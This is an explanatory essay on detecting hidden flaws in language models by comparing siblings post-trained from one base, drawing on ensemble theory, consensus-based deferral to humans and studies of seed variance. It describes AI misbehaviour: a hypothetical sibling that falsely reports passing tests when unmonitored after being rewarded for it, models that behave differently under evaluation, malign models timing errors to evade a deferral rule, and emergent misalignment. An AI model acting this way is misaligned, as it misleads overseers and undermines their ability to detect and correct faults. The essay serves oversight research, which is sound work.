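# Disagreement among models post-trained from one base as a signal of hidden flaws

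## The proposal: post-train one base several times and compare the results

Developers train large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, in two stages. Pretraining produces a general predictor of text, and post-training turns that predictor into an assistant. A developer can run post-training several times from the same pretrained model to get several assistants. One proposal in AI safety is to compare these assistants and treat differences in their behavior as a warning that at least one may have a flaw that no test has found.

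The proposal is meant to help developers find flaws that their tests miss. Alignment researchers call a model corrigible if it does nothing to stop its developers from retraining it or switching it off. Corrigibility is of no use until somebody suspects a fault, and a developer's suspicions come mostly from tests. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, point out that a fixed set of evaluations can detect only what its designers set out to measure. A hidden flaw, meaning an unwanted disposition that the developer's tests have not revealed, can therefore persist even in a perfectly corrigible model.

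*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes one such case. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired model gave almost no harmful answers on the standard test. When the researchers began the conversation with a coding instruction, the rate of harmful answers rose tenfold, to 0.41%. Some models can also tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to a press release for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

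### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, a developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of pieces of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is the base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and a post-trained model respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a convention on plant varieties. The post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, named Bush, gave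 his dates in office and stopped.

Post-training covers everything after that point. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to reproduce example answers token by token. In preference optimisation, people or other models mark which of two whole answers is better, and training moves the network towards the preferred kind and away from the rejected one. One way to do this is to train a reward model, a second network that learns to predict those judgements, and use its scores to guide the assistant's training. Direct preference optimisation, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs of answers themselves. Reinforcement learning has the network produce its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from a reward model or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of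 the result. Each method can introduce flaws in a different way. Example answers may contain bad habits, judges may prefer flattery, and an automatic check may accept a shortcut.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team post-trained its base into three variants, including one that writes out its reasoning before it answers and one that answers directly. For the larger reasoning model, which has 32 billion weights, training the base took about 47 days and post-training took about 9. That difference is the practical reason to repeat only post-training. The 47 days include a late stage in which the team mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the text, so even a base model may already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like material.

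### What changes between runs

A run is one complete execution of a training procedure, ending in one model. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices made during training. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), the seed changes both the order of the training examples and the starting values of the parameters during fine-tuning. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), the post-training seed sets only the order. A run that updates the base's own weights doesn't draw random starting values, because it starts from the values that pretraining left.

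New weights do come in with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. *AILoRA* (2025) gives the standard form:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is an m × n matrix of the base's weights, B is m × r, and A is r × n, where r is much smaller than both m and n. α sets the size of the change. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A starts with random values and B starts with zeros, so their product is zero and every LoRA run begins as an exact copy of the base, whatever its seed.

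A recipe is the choice of data, algorithms and settings for a stage of training, such as the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is. A developer can change the seed alone, the post-training data, or the method, which here means the rest of the recipe.

### The comparison, step by step

The developer post-trains one base k times to produce k sibling models, then gives each model the same inputs. Each model needs to answer each input several times, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, and even two identical copies would give different answers. Chang and colleagues sample 20 responses from each model to each prompt and compare the share that are not refusals.

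If the developer already has a score for some behaviour, they can measure disagreement by the spread of that score across the siblings. Itzhak and colleagues use the standard deviation across models that differ only in seed. A hidden flaw has no score yet, so the developer has to look for differences without choosing a behaviour in advance. Kempf and colleagues work on model diffing, the automatic search for systematic differences between two models. In one of their methods, both models answer 1,000 prompts from real conversations, and a language model describes how each pair of answers differs. The program groups the differences that recur and turns each group into a hypothesis of the form "model A does X more than model B". A judge model then tests the hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts. They compared fine-tuned models with their originals and one version of a product with another, not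 siblings, but a developer can apply the same steps to each pair of siblings, which means ten comparisons for five siblings.

The developer can also compare internals, such as the patterns of activity inside each network. A difference in answers or internals is only a reason to investigate. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which looks for features present in one network and absent from another, recommends its method as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns", to be followed by rigorous validation. For siblings, validation means reading the answers that differ, writing a test for the suspected behaviour and searching the training data for a cause.

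Comparing the models' answers does not require labels for the correct ones. The idea comes from ensemble uncertainty, which uses disagreement among separately trained models to find inputs on which at least one of them is wrong. However, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) argue in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that disagreement exposes only part of the error. Without labels, the overseer also does not learn which sibling is wrong.

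### A dishonest assistant, twice over

An assistant might report its results dishonestly when the conversation has few signs of oversight. Researchers can train this kind of flaw into a model on purpose. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses test models whose training examples were written in pairs by a language model. The examples in each pair differed only in the level of oversight, with the misbehaviour in the low-oversight half.

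Suppose a developer post-trains five siblings with different seeds and asks each to run a program's tests and report the outcome. The program fails the tests. When told that an engineer will repeat the tests, all five siblings report the failure. When told that nobody will read the logs, four report the failure and one reports success. Early in its reinforcement learning, that sibling happened to produce a false report in a task whose automatic check covered only the report. The reward made further false reports more likely. The other four siblings never produced a false report during training, so they were never rewarded for one. This is a run-specific flaw, meaning that only some siblings have it. Because the siblings' reports contradict each other, the overseer can see that something is wrong without knowing whether the program works.

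The comparison would miss the flaw if the base had picked up the habit so firmly from its pretraining text that all five runs kept it. All five siblings would then report success when nobody will read the logs, and the overseer would see no difference to investigate, just as with five honest assistants. She could still catch this shared flaw by giving a single assistant both versions of the job and noticing that the report changes. But that is an ordinary test, and to write it she must already suspect that oversight affects the report.

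### Which variation exposes which flaw

A flaw can come from chance in one run, from the post-training data, from the post-training method or from the base. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example of a flaw that comes from the data. The smaller Olmo 3 model's sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled in the preference stage, but it rose less when the authors used only the part of the preference data for which GPT-4.1 had picked the better answers. Repeating the run with only a new seed would have used the same data.

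Varying a factor exposes only flaws that depend on that factor. The table applies this rule to flaws with a single source.

| Source of the flaw | Change the seed | Change the post-training data | Change the post-training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in one run | Can expose it | Can expose it, since chance changes too | Can expose it, since chance changes too |
| Post-training data | No | Can expose it, if the new data lack the fault | No |
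| Post-training method | No | No | Can expose it, if the new method lacks the fault |
| Base model | No | No | No |

The base row has no entry in the developer's favour because every sibling starts from the same weights. *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a theoretical paper from 2026, also concludes that if a shared pretrained network creates a blind spot, rerunning only the fine-tuning cannot generally repair it.

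A flaw may have more than one source. The one dishonest sibling described above resulted from both a weak automatic check, which rewarded false reports, and a chance event, which produced the first one. Changing either could have produced a difference between siblings. A flaw can also come partly from the base. Itzhak and colleagues distinguish a latent bias, which a model acquires in pretraining, from the observed bias in its answers, which later training can modify. If the base supplies only a leaning, and whether it appears in the answers depends on the seed, then changing the seed can expose the flaw.

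The siblings in the first row differ in their chance events as well as their data, so either could cause a difference in their results. Itzhak and colleagues handle this by training each of two base models on each of two sets of instruction data, with three seeds per combination.

### The argument in three premises

The case for the proposal, for any given hidden flaw, comes down to this:

1. The flaw differs between runs.
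2. The difference shows on something that the overseer measures.
3. The overseer can tell the difference from harmless variation.

If all three premises hold, the comparison gives a usable warning. The probability that they all hold is the probability of premise 1, times that of premise 2 given premise 1, times that of premise 3 given both. If, for illustration, each of these probabilities were one half, the comparison would catch one hidden flaw in eight.

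Premise 2 can fail even when the siblings differ, because the inputs may never bring the difference out. The false test report, for example, requires a task that gives the model something to report and hints that nobody will check. The behavior may also be too rare to show up in a small sample. If a sibling misbehaved in 0.41% of its answers, the rate in the GPT-4o case, then 20 answers to the right prompt would include a bad one only about 8% of the time, and 1,000 answers about 98% of the time. Some differences may not appear in the text at all. Kempf and colleagues studied a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. The model never stated this assumption in response to their prompts, so comparing outputs on those prompts could not have revealed it. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token, which can differ even when the visible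 answers look alike.

Premise 3 fails in the opposite way, because the comparison produces too many leads. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that one used tables in 13.9% of its answers and the other in 0.7%. Nobody needs a warning about that difference, but ranking differences by frequency would put it above a false report that turns up in one answer out of hundreds.

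Premises 1 and 3 are also in tension. Siblings that differ only in seed should behave similarly, so an unexplained difference between them deserves attention, but changing only the seed exposes the fewest kinds of flaw. Changing the data and the method can expose more kinds, but it also produces many differences that the developer intended. For example, the reasoning and direct-answer variants of Olmo 3 share a base and differ in almost every reply, as Ettinger and colleagues intended.

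## What ensemble disagreement measures and what it leaves out

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task whose outputs are compared or combined. Most theory about ensemble disagreement concerns predictions that can be checked against a correct answer, such as the label of a picture or the next word of a text. In that setting, we can say exactly how much of the models' error shows up as disagreement. The proposal to compare sibling models applies this result to conduct.

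### Deep ensembles

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, giving high probabilities to wrong answers. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a remedy that requires no new kind of network. The developer trains about five networks on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and order of examples, and averages their predicted probabilities. The random starting weights and shuffling gave the networks enough variety. Training each network on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, made the predictions worse.

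Disagreement can indicate uncertainty because all the networks fit the training data about equally well. They tend to agree when the data determine the answer; otherwise, each network's answer depends on its random start and the order of its examples. This condition is called underspecification, meaning that training data and tests can't distinguish between several models that score alike but behave differently elsewhere.

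To test the method on unfamiliar inputs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then gave them letters. Since no letter is a digit, a network should spread its probability widely across the ten digits. The averaged prediction did spread out, and more so as they averaged more networks. But the networks agreed most on the letter I because it looks like a 1, so the disagreement score stayed low even though their answers were wrong.

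The same limit appears in their results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A single network mislabelled 22.2% of the pictures, the average of five networks mislabelled 19.1%, and the average of ten mislabelled 18.7%. Averaging removes a mistake only when the networks make different ones, so most of the mistakes here were either shared by the networks or due to pictures that no network could have labelled reliably.

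### Telling disagreement from noise

A prediction of 50% can mean that the outcome really is a coin toss, or that the model doesn't know. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, devised a score that separates the two. They were working on active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that a person should label next, and labels for coin tosses are a waste of the person's time. They called the score BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement:

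BALD(x) = H[average prediction for x] − average of H[each model's prediction for x]

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. With natural logarithms, it is 0 nats when one outcome is certain and 0.693 nats when two outcomes are equally likely. Formally, BALD is the mutual information between the answer and the model's parameters, which is the average amount of information the answer would provide about which candidate model is right.

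If one model gives an outcome a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, their average is 0.5. The average has an entropy of 0.693, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.056. BALD is the difference, 0.637. If both models give 0.5, the average and the individual predictions all have an entropy of 0.693, so BALD is 0. BALD is highest when the models are individually confident and contradict each other.

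BALD does not distinguish contradictions that matter from those that don't. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that uncertainty about a model's parameters can differ from uncertainty about its predictions, and that BALD does not account for which inputs people will want predictions for. Harmless formatting differences between siblings would raise the score just as other differences do.

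A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the second term of the formula, the models' own entropy, includes ignorance shared by all the models as well as noise in the world. Two models that both give an outcome a probability of 0.5 have a BALD score of 0, whether the outcome is a coin toss or something they have both failed to learn.

### Visible and invisible error

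Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore prefer a measure that they can tie directly to error. They measure a language model's error by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is not fully predictable. This minimum is the irreducible floor, and a model's error is its loss above the floor. For a single context, if p is the true distribution of the next word and q is the model's prediction, that error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q:

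KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]

The sum runs over the possible words y. The divergence is 0 when q equals p and positive otherwise.

The next step is to pool the members' predictions. A geometric pool multiplies the probabilities that the S members give to each word, takes the S-th root of each product and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With q̄ for the pooled prediction, the average error of the members splits exactly in two:

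(1/S) Σ KL(p‖qₛ) = (1/S) Σ KL(q̄‖qₛ) + KL(p‖q̄)

The first term on the right is the spread, the part of the members' average error that shows up as disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it the visible part. It does not contain p, so an overseer can compute it without knowing the right answer. The other term is the error of the pooled prediction, which can't be computed from the models alone. Because this term is never negative, the members' average error is at least as large as the spread.

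Suppose there are two possible outcomes, one of which has a true probability of 0.9. If both members give it 0.5, each has an error of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats. The pooled prediction is also 0.5, so the spread is 0 and reflects none of this error.

If one member gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.5, the square roots of the products are 0.6708 for the likelier outcome and 0.2236 for the other. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become 0.75 and 0.25. The accurate member has no error and the other has an error of 0.368, so the average is 0.184. The pooled prediction has an error of 0.072, and the remaining 0.112 is the spread. The spread also equals the negative logarithm of 0.8944, the sum of the two square roots before rescaling. The overseer can therefore see about 61% of the average error.

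| Predictions of the two members | Pooled prediction | Average error | Spread (visible) | Error of the pool (invisible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.184 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.758 | 0 | 1.758 |

The two models that predict 0.5 share a flaw. Both are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, so comparing them cannot reveal the error. Of their 0.693 nats of entropy, 0.325 is chance, the entropy of the true probability of 0.9, and the other 0.368 is error. Someone who saw only the total might attribute it all to chance. The pair at 0.1 is worse because both models are confidently wrong, and neither their disagreement nor their own uncertainty would give an overseer any reason to investigate.

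If post-training leaves an error from the base in every sibling, disagreement among the siblings does not reveal it. Adding siblings gives a better estimate of the spread but does not expose the shared error. For example, if every sibling predicts 0.5, the average is 0.5 even with a thousand siblings.

### How the two parts change with model size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both the spread and the invisible error on recent web text, using 72 comparisons between public models and 35 settings of small models that they trained themselves. Both shrink roughly as a power of N, the number of weights. The spread falls as N to the power −0.08 to −0.20, depending on the family of models. The invisible error falls faster, with exponents between −0.17 and −0.33, so the visible share of the error rises with size. In one family of DataDecide models, which differ only in seed, the exponents are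 −0.152 and −0.256, which means that models ten times larger have about 30% less spread and about 45% less invisible error.

This would be good news for anyone who relies on disagreement, but it depends on an estimate of the irreducible floor, which nobody can observe directly. The floor is estimated at 0.317 nats per byte of text, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334, and the invisible error is whatever remains of the pool's loss after subtracting the floor and the measured spread. The spread doesn't depend on the floor, but the visible share does, and for some values of the floor it grows only slightly. The form of the trend is also unsettled. The models available so far fit a power law in the invisible error and a power law in the total error about equally well, although the second would eventually push the visible share past 100%, which is impossible.

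The paper also examines whether spread is large in the contexts where a model's error is large. Because the true distribution was unavailable, it estimates error against the predictions of a fixed reference model, such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for the smaller Qwen models. Among the larger public models, spread predicted this estimated error better than a single model's entropy did. This is good evidence that disagreement can find mistakes, but it doesn't cover mistakes that the small models share with their reference, because the estimate leaves those out.

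These trends also come from a different kind of ensemble. The members that differed only in seed were each pretrained separately and scored on predicting text, not on how they behave as assistants. Post-trained siblings share all of pretraining, and in the same experiments the spread shrank as members shared more of their training. So we can't assume that the visible share also rises for post-trained siblings without measuring it.

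### Asking a human whenever the candidates disagree

An overseer could have the system stop and ask a human whenever its candidate models disagree, as well as investigating the disagreement afterwards. The strongest theoretical form of this idea is in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which proves that a learner built this way is safe in a precisely defined sense.

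Their learner tries to act as a human demonstrator would. It has a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that rises when the model predicts the demonstrator's actions well. At every step the learner proceeds as follows:

1. It ranks the candidates by weight and selects the leading ones. A candidate qualifies if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all candidates ranked at or above it.
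2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives to that action.
3. It acts with those probabilities, and with whatever probability is left over it hands the choice to the demonstrator.

With two actions and two leading candidates, one candidate might assign the actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other assigns 0.5 to each. The lowest probability for each action is then 0.5 and 0.1, respectively. These add up to 0.6, so the learner asks for help the remaining 40% of the time. If both candidates assign 0.5 to each action, the lowest probabilities add up to 1 and the learner never asks.

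Cohen and colleagues tested this on an imaginary travel agency, where the demonstrator chooses restaurants for three clients who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. The learner starts with about half a million candidates. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left.

The proof works because a minimum cannot exceed any of the values it is taken over. As long as the correct model of the demonstrator is among the leading candidates, the learner cannot take an action on its own initiative more often than the demonstrator would. The correct model stays among the leading candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that probability is at least 99.9%. Cohen and colleagues derive their main result from this, showing that a disaster that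 would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the learner in charge, provided that the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

They also prove that requests for help become rarer over time, but the bound is very loose. It limits the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking. With two actions and the values of w and α above, the limit is about 5 × 10³⁴, so the learner could ask at every step for longer than any system will run without exceeding it. The travel-agency learner asked for help far less than its bound allows, and Cohen and colleagues consider the bound's dependence on w a weakness.

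The guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that the correct model of the demonstrator is among the candidates from the start. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is infeasible in many real settings and suggest that a close approximation might be enough. An overseer may need less than this, because a candidate can block a disastrous action without being right about everything, as long as it gives that action a low probability and stays among the top-ranked candidates.

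Even the softer requirement fails if every candidate was post-trained from the same flawed base. Suppose the flaw gives each of these siblings at least a 30% chance of filing a false report in some situation where the demonstrator never would. The lowest probability on the list is then at least 30%, and the learner files false reports at that rate without asking the human. Corrections from the human do not solve the problem, because they only shift weight from one sibling to another. The learner is also unlikely to receive the relevant correction, since it asks only where the siblings differ.

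### Replies to the guarantee

Cohen presented the result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* as a way to limit what a trained model with goals of its own could accomplish. Another post from 2021, *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* by abramdemski, raises several objections. It calls the method the consensus algorithm and describes a version for deep learning that closely resembles the proposal to compare siblings. The developer runs the training algorithm 100 times with different starting values and settings, and the system gives an output only when the resulting models agree. A single benign model can then stop all the malign ones, which can only agree with it or block the output.

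The number of runs needed depends on how often training produces a safe model. The post estimates that about ten would be enough if one run in ten produced a safe model, and about 10,000 if one in 10,000 did. The first estimate is somewhat optimistic, because ten independent runs would include at least one safe model 65% of the time, and reaching 95% would take 29 runs.

Those figures assume that the runs are independent, which the post's author doubts. In the author's view, whether a run produces a safe model depends mostly on the training method, so runs that use the same method tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the chance of getting at least one safe model is 10% whether there is one run or a thousand. The same reasoning applies more strongly to siblings, which share a base as well as a method.

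The benign model must also predict well enough to stay in the leading group. If a malign candidate predicts the demonstrator better for a while, the benign one can lose so much weight that it drops out, and the remaining candidates can then agree on something harmful. This is a practical worry for any system that discards lower-scoring models, since a model that does not exploit a faulty test may well score lower on it.

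The post treats as decisive the objection that malign models could choose when the system asks for help. A self-driving car, for example, might ask in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. One answer is that a model gets few chances to do this, because each deliberate error reduces its weight. Another is that an imitator would in any case do what the human does when called upon. This is a weaker answer if the driver has stopped paying attention because the car usually drives itself. An overseer who compares sibling models before release is affected just as much by their lack of independence, but the objection about timing matters less for her because she chooses the inputs and nothing urgent depends on the result.

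Cohen and Hutter, who co-wrote the paper, have since argued that the danger is smaller than it seemed. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they examine several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including one that it might be deceptively aligned, and find fault with each. Even if they are right, their conclusion covers only models trained to imitate. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it can reinforce behaviour that no human demonstrated.

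### Where the analogy with prediction error fails

Misaligned dispositions differ from wrong guesses about the next word in several ways that affect the theory. The most basic difference is that a prediction problem has a correct answer. If two models give different probabilities for the same event, at least one of them is wrong, but two assistants can give different answers to the same request for advice while both doing what the developer wants.

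In the notation above, p was a single distribution. For much of an assistant's behaviour, such as how often it uses tables, the developer would accept a range of distributions. Two siblings can differ while both staying within that range, so the spread between them is positive even though their error, measured from the nearest acceptable behaviour, is zero. In such cases the spread is not a lower bound on error. It still is one where facts or instructions leave one acceptable answer, as when an assistant reports a test result.

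Another difference is that prediction errors tend to come from ignorance, which is why the digit networks diverged on letters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues likewise found that spread is concentrated on words that are hard to predict and can be several times higher on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas. A model that gives a false report about a failed test doesn't have to predict anything difficult, because it can read the test output. An overseer therefore can't count on siblings to diverge in dangerous situations merely because those situations are unusual.

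But when a competent flaw does differ between runs, the signal is strong. In the earlier example, four of the five siblings report the failed test and one reports success. If each does so with a probability of 0.99, their average probability of reporting success is 0.206, and BALD is 0.45 nats. Houlsby and colleagues designed the score to find this pattern, in which models give confident but contradictory answers.

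But BALD is 0 in the version of the job where all five siblings report the failure, and averaging over many inputs hides such a flaw almost completely. If a spread of 0.112 nats occurs in one context out of 10,000 and the siblings agree everywhere else, the average is about 0.00001 nats. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* makes a related point about theory. Existing theory would apply to a model that behaves well in training and pursues unwanted goals afterwards if one defined this as generalising badly. However, a guarantee that errors are rare still allows an error at the worst possible moment, and a model with goals of its own, unlike one that makes random mistakes, might choose that moment.

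The training target may also be wrong, in which case growing agreement among siblings is not a sign of growing knowledge. In ensemble theory, more data reduces the models' uncertainty by bringing them closer to the truth, whereas more post-training brings siblings closer to whatever earns the reward. If an automatic check accepts false reports, a group of five siblings could go from one dishonest member to five with longer training, and their disagreement would disappear as the flaw became more common. Ensembles of reward models have the same problem when they learn from biased human judgements.

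The division into visible and invisible parts still holds, because the algebra works for any choice of p. If p is the conduct that the developer wants in a situation with one acceptable answer, a fault common to all the siblings counts toward the pool's error. The deferral rule also still works if post-training has produced at least one honest sibling, even if most siblings are dishonest. Suppose four of the five siblings would falsely report success with a probability of 0.99 and the fifth with a probability of 0.01. The lowest probability that any sibling gives each of the two reports is then 0.01, so a system that followed the rule would hand the job to a human 98% of the time.

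## Flaws that change with the post-training seed

Comparing sibling models to find hidden flaws relies on the flaws differing between runs. The cleanest way to test this is to change only the seed, because any difference is then due to chance and not to the developer's choices. Researchers have found several kinds of bad behaviour that vary with the seed, and some that appear in every run.

### Underspecification

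Developers usually judge a model by its score on held-out data, meaning examples of the same kind as the training data that the model has not seen. The score estimates the model's risk:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here f is the model, X is an input, Y is the correct answer, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction and E is the average over data like the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models for which this risk is about equally low. The seed can then determine which one the developer gets.

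They distinguish underspecification from a fault in the data. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious ones. Using the ink improved the network's score, so a second run on the same pictures should learn to use it too, making it a shared flaw. Under underspecification, the sound method and the shortcut score equally well, so two runs can end up with different flaws.

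To look for underspecification in language models, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early Google language model, five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each of the five networks 20 times for each of several tasks, which gave 100 models per task. In one task, the model rates how similar two sentences are. The researchers used a stress test, which targets one particular weakness, to check whether these ratings depended on gender stereotypes. They had each model compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. For each model, they then measured the correlation between the difference in the two ratings and the real share of women in each profession. A model whose ratings didn't depend on gender would show a correlation near zero.

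The 100 models scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, with correlations to human ratings between 0.87 and 0.90, but their correlations with the employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5% and gender correlations from 0.26 to 0.51. A model's accuracy was almost unrelated to how stereotyped it was, so choosing the most accurate run would have left the degree of stereotyping to chance.

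The pretraining seed accounts for about 30% of the variance in the gender correlation in the first task and 26% in the second, and the fine-tuning seed accounts for the rest. These shares are calculated from F, the ratio of the variance between the pretrained networks to the variance among fine-tunings of the same network, which D'Amour and colleagues report as 9.66 for the first task and 7.91 for the second. With 20 fine-tunings per network, the pretraining seed's share is about (F − 1)/(F + 19). The shares are rough because there were only five pretrained networks.

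One of their analyses comes close to a comparison of siblings. They looked for the main pattern in how the similarity ratings of the 20 fine-tunings of a single pretrained network differed from the group average. This pattern accounted for 22% of the variation, and the models at its two extremes differed in whether they treated "woman" and "mechanic" as contradictory. The analysis needed no score for stereotyping, which is encouraging for anyone looking for a flaw that hasn't been identified yet. But the researchers had chosen sentences about gender and professions, so they already knew what kind of flaw to look for.

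In another task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test, but their scores differed much more on most of the stress tests. A model's result on one stress test usually didn't predict its result on another well, so a developer who discards the siblings that fail one test can't assume that the rest are free of other flaws.

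These experiments are old, and they used BERT, which has 340 million weights and was fine-tuned for a single task each time. But much larger models also vary on some measures and not on others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tunings of a model with 35 billion weights that differed only in seed. All three models reasoned in Greek, as intended, but the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Refusals vary less. Chang and colleagues found that almost the same jailbreaks succeed against siblings with different post-training seeds, although the seed accounts for 19% of the variance in how often they succeed.

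### Path dependence

Path dependence is the degree to which small changes in training lead to different final models. For example, it is high if a network that happens to learn a shortcut early never learns the sound method, because the shortcut has already removed most of the error that drives learning. It is low if later training replaces the early shortcuts with the same solution in every run.

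If path dependence is high, siblings can have different flaws, so comparing them is informative. But finding no flaws in one sibling is weak evidence that the next has none, so a developer who retrains has to test again. If path dependence is low, reruns produce the same outcome, including the same flaws. Test results for one sibling therefore apply to the others, but comparing siblings reveals almost nothing.

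Path dependence can differ between kinds of training and between properties of the same model. The BERT models had about the same accuracy whatever the seed, but their use of stereotypes depended on it. Reinforcement learning may be more path dependent than supervised fine-tuning because the model trains on its own answers. An early accident can change what it trains on next, as with the sibling that stumbled on a false test report. In supervised fine-tuning, every run uses the same examples in a different order. Most of the evidence about seeds comes from supervised fine-tuning, so it may understate how much siblings differ after reinforcement learning.

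Reruns that agree can be given too much weight, because nearly all seeds can lead to one outcome while a small deliberate change to the recipe leads to another. If only one random start in 10¹⁵ led to the second outcome, no developer could find it by rerunning. But about 50 yes-or-no choices are enough to pick out one possibility in 10¹⁵, and a recipe contains many more than that. In one toy example, a network with two layers of 500 neurons was trained on simple data with a penalty on large weights for the first 100 steps and no penalty afterwards. It settled on a different way of dividing the data than it did with no penalty at all, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 further steps.

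Some researchers would still call such training low in path dependence, since chance almost never changes the outcome. This disagreement is about terminology, because both sides accept that a deliberate change can redirect the training. A developer can therefore treat agreement across seeds as evidence only about the recipe that produced those models. The next version of the assistant will have a slightly different recipe, and the old reruns can't show that its behaviour will stay the same.

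### Harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the seed affects whether a model carries out harmful requests. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers, after safety-related questions had been removed. They trained each model on each collection five times, with a different seed each time and five passes through the data per run. They also did a further set of runs on answers that Llama had generated. They saved a copy of the model after every pass, which gave 150 checkpoints in total.

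They gave the models 440 unsafe instructions, and another model judged whether each answer gave substantial help. The harmfulness score is the share of answers judged to do so. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 instructions. If random sampling of the answers were the only source of variation, five scores near 0.78 would typically span less than 0.05.

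A developer who ran only one of these seeds could badly misjudge how harmful the recipe makes the model. Still, fine-tuning on either collection made the models substantially more harmful with every seed. Comparing the five siblings with one another would have shown that some were worse than others, but the developer would have had to compare them with the model they started from to learn that all five had become less safe.

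Models fine-tuned on Llama's own answers to the same questions were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the new content of the data weakens the safeguards more than the mechanics of fine-tuning do, which would explain why no seed avoided the problem.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows from fine-tuning on a narrow task. In the first reported case, GPT-4o talked about harming people and taking over the world after being fine-tuned on insecure code, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a post from the team that discovered the effect, warns that the size of the effect varies between models whose fine-tuning differs only in the seed, and recommends training at least a couple of models for every setup.

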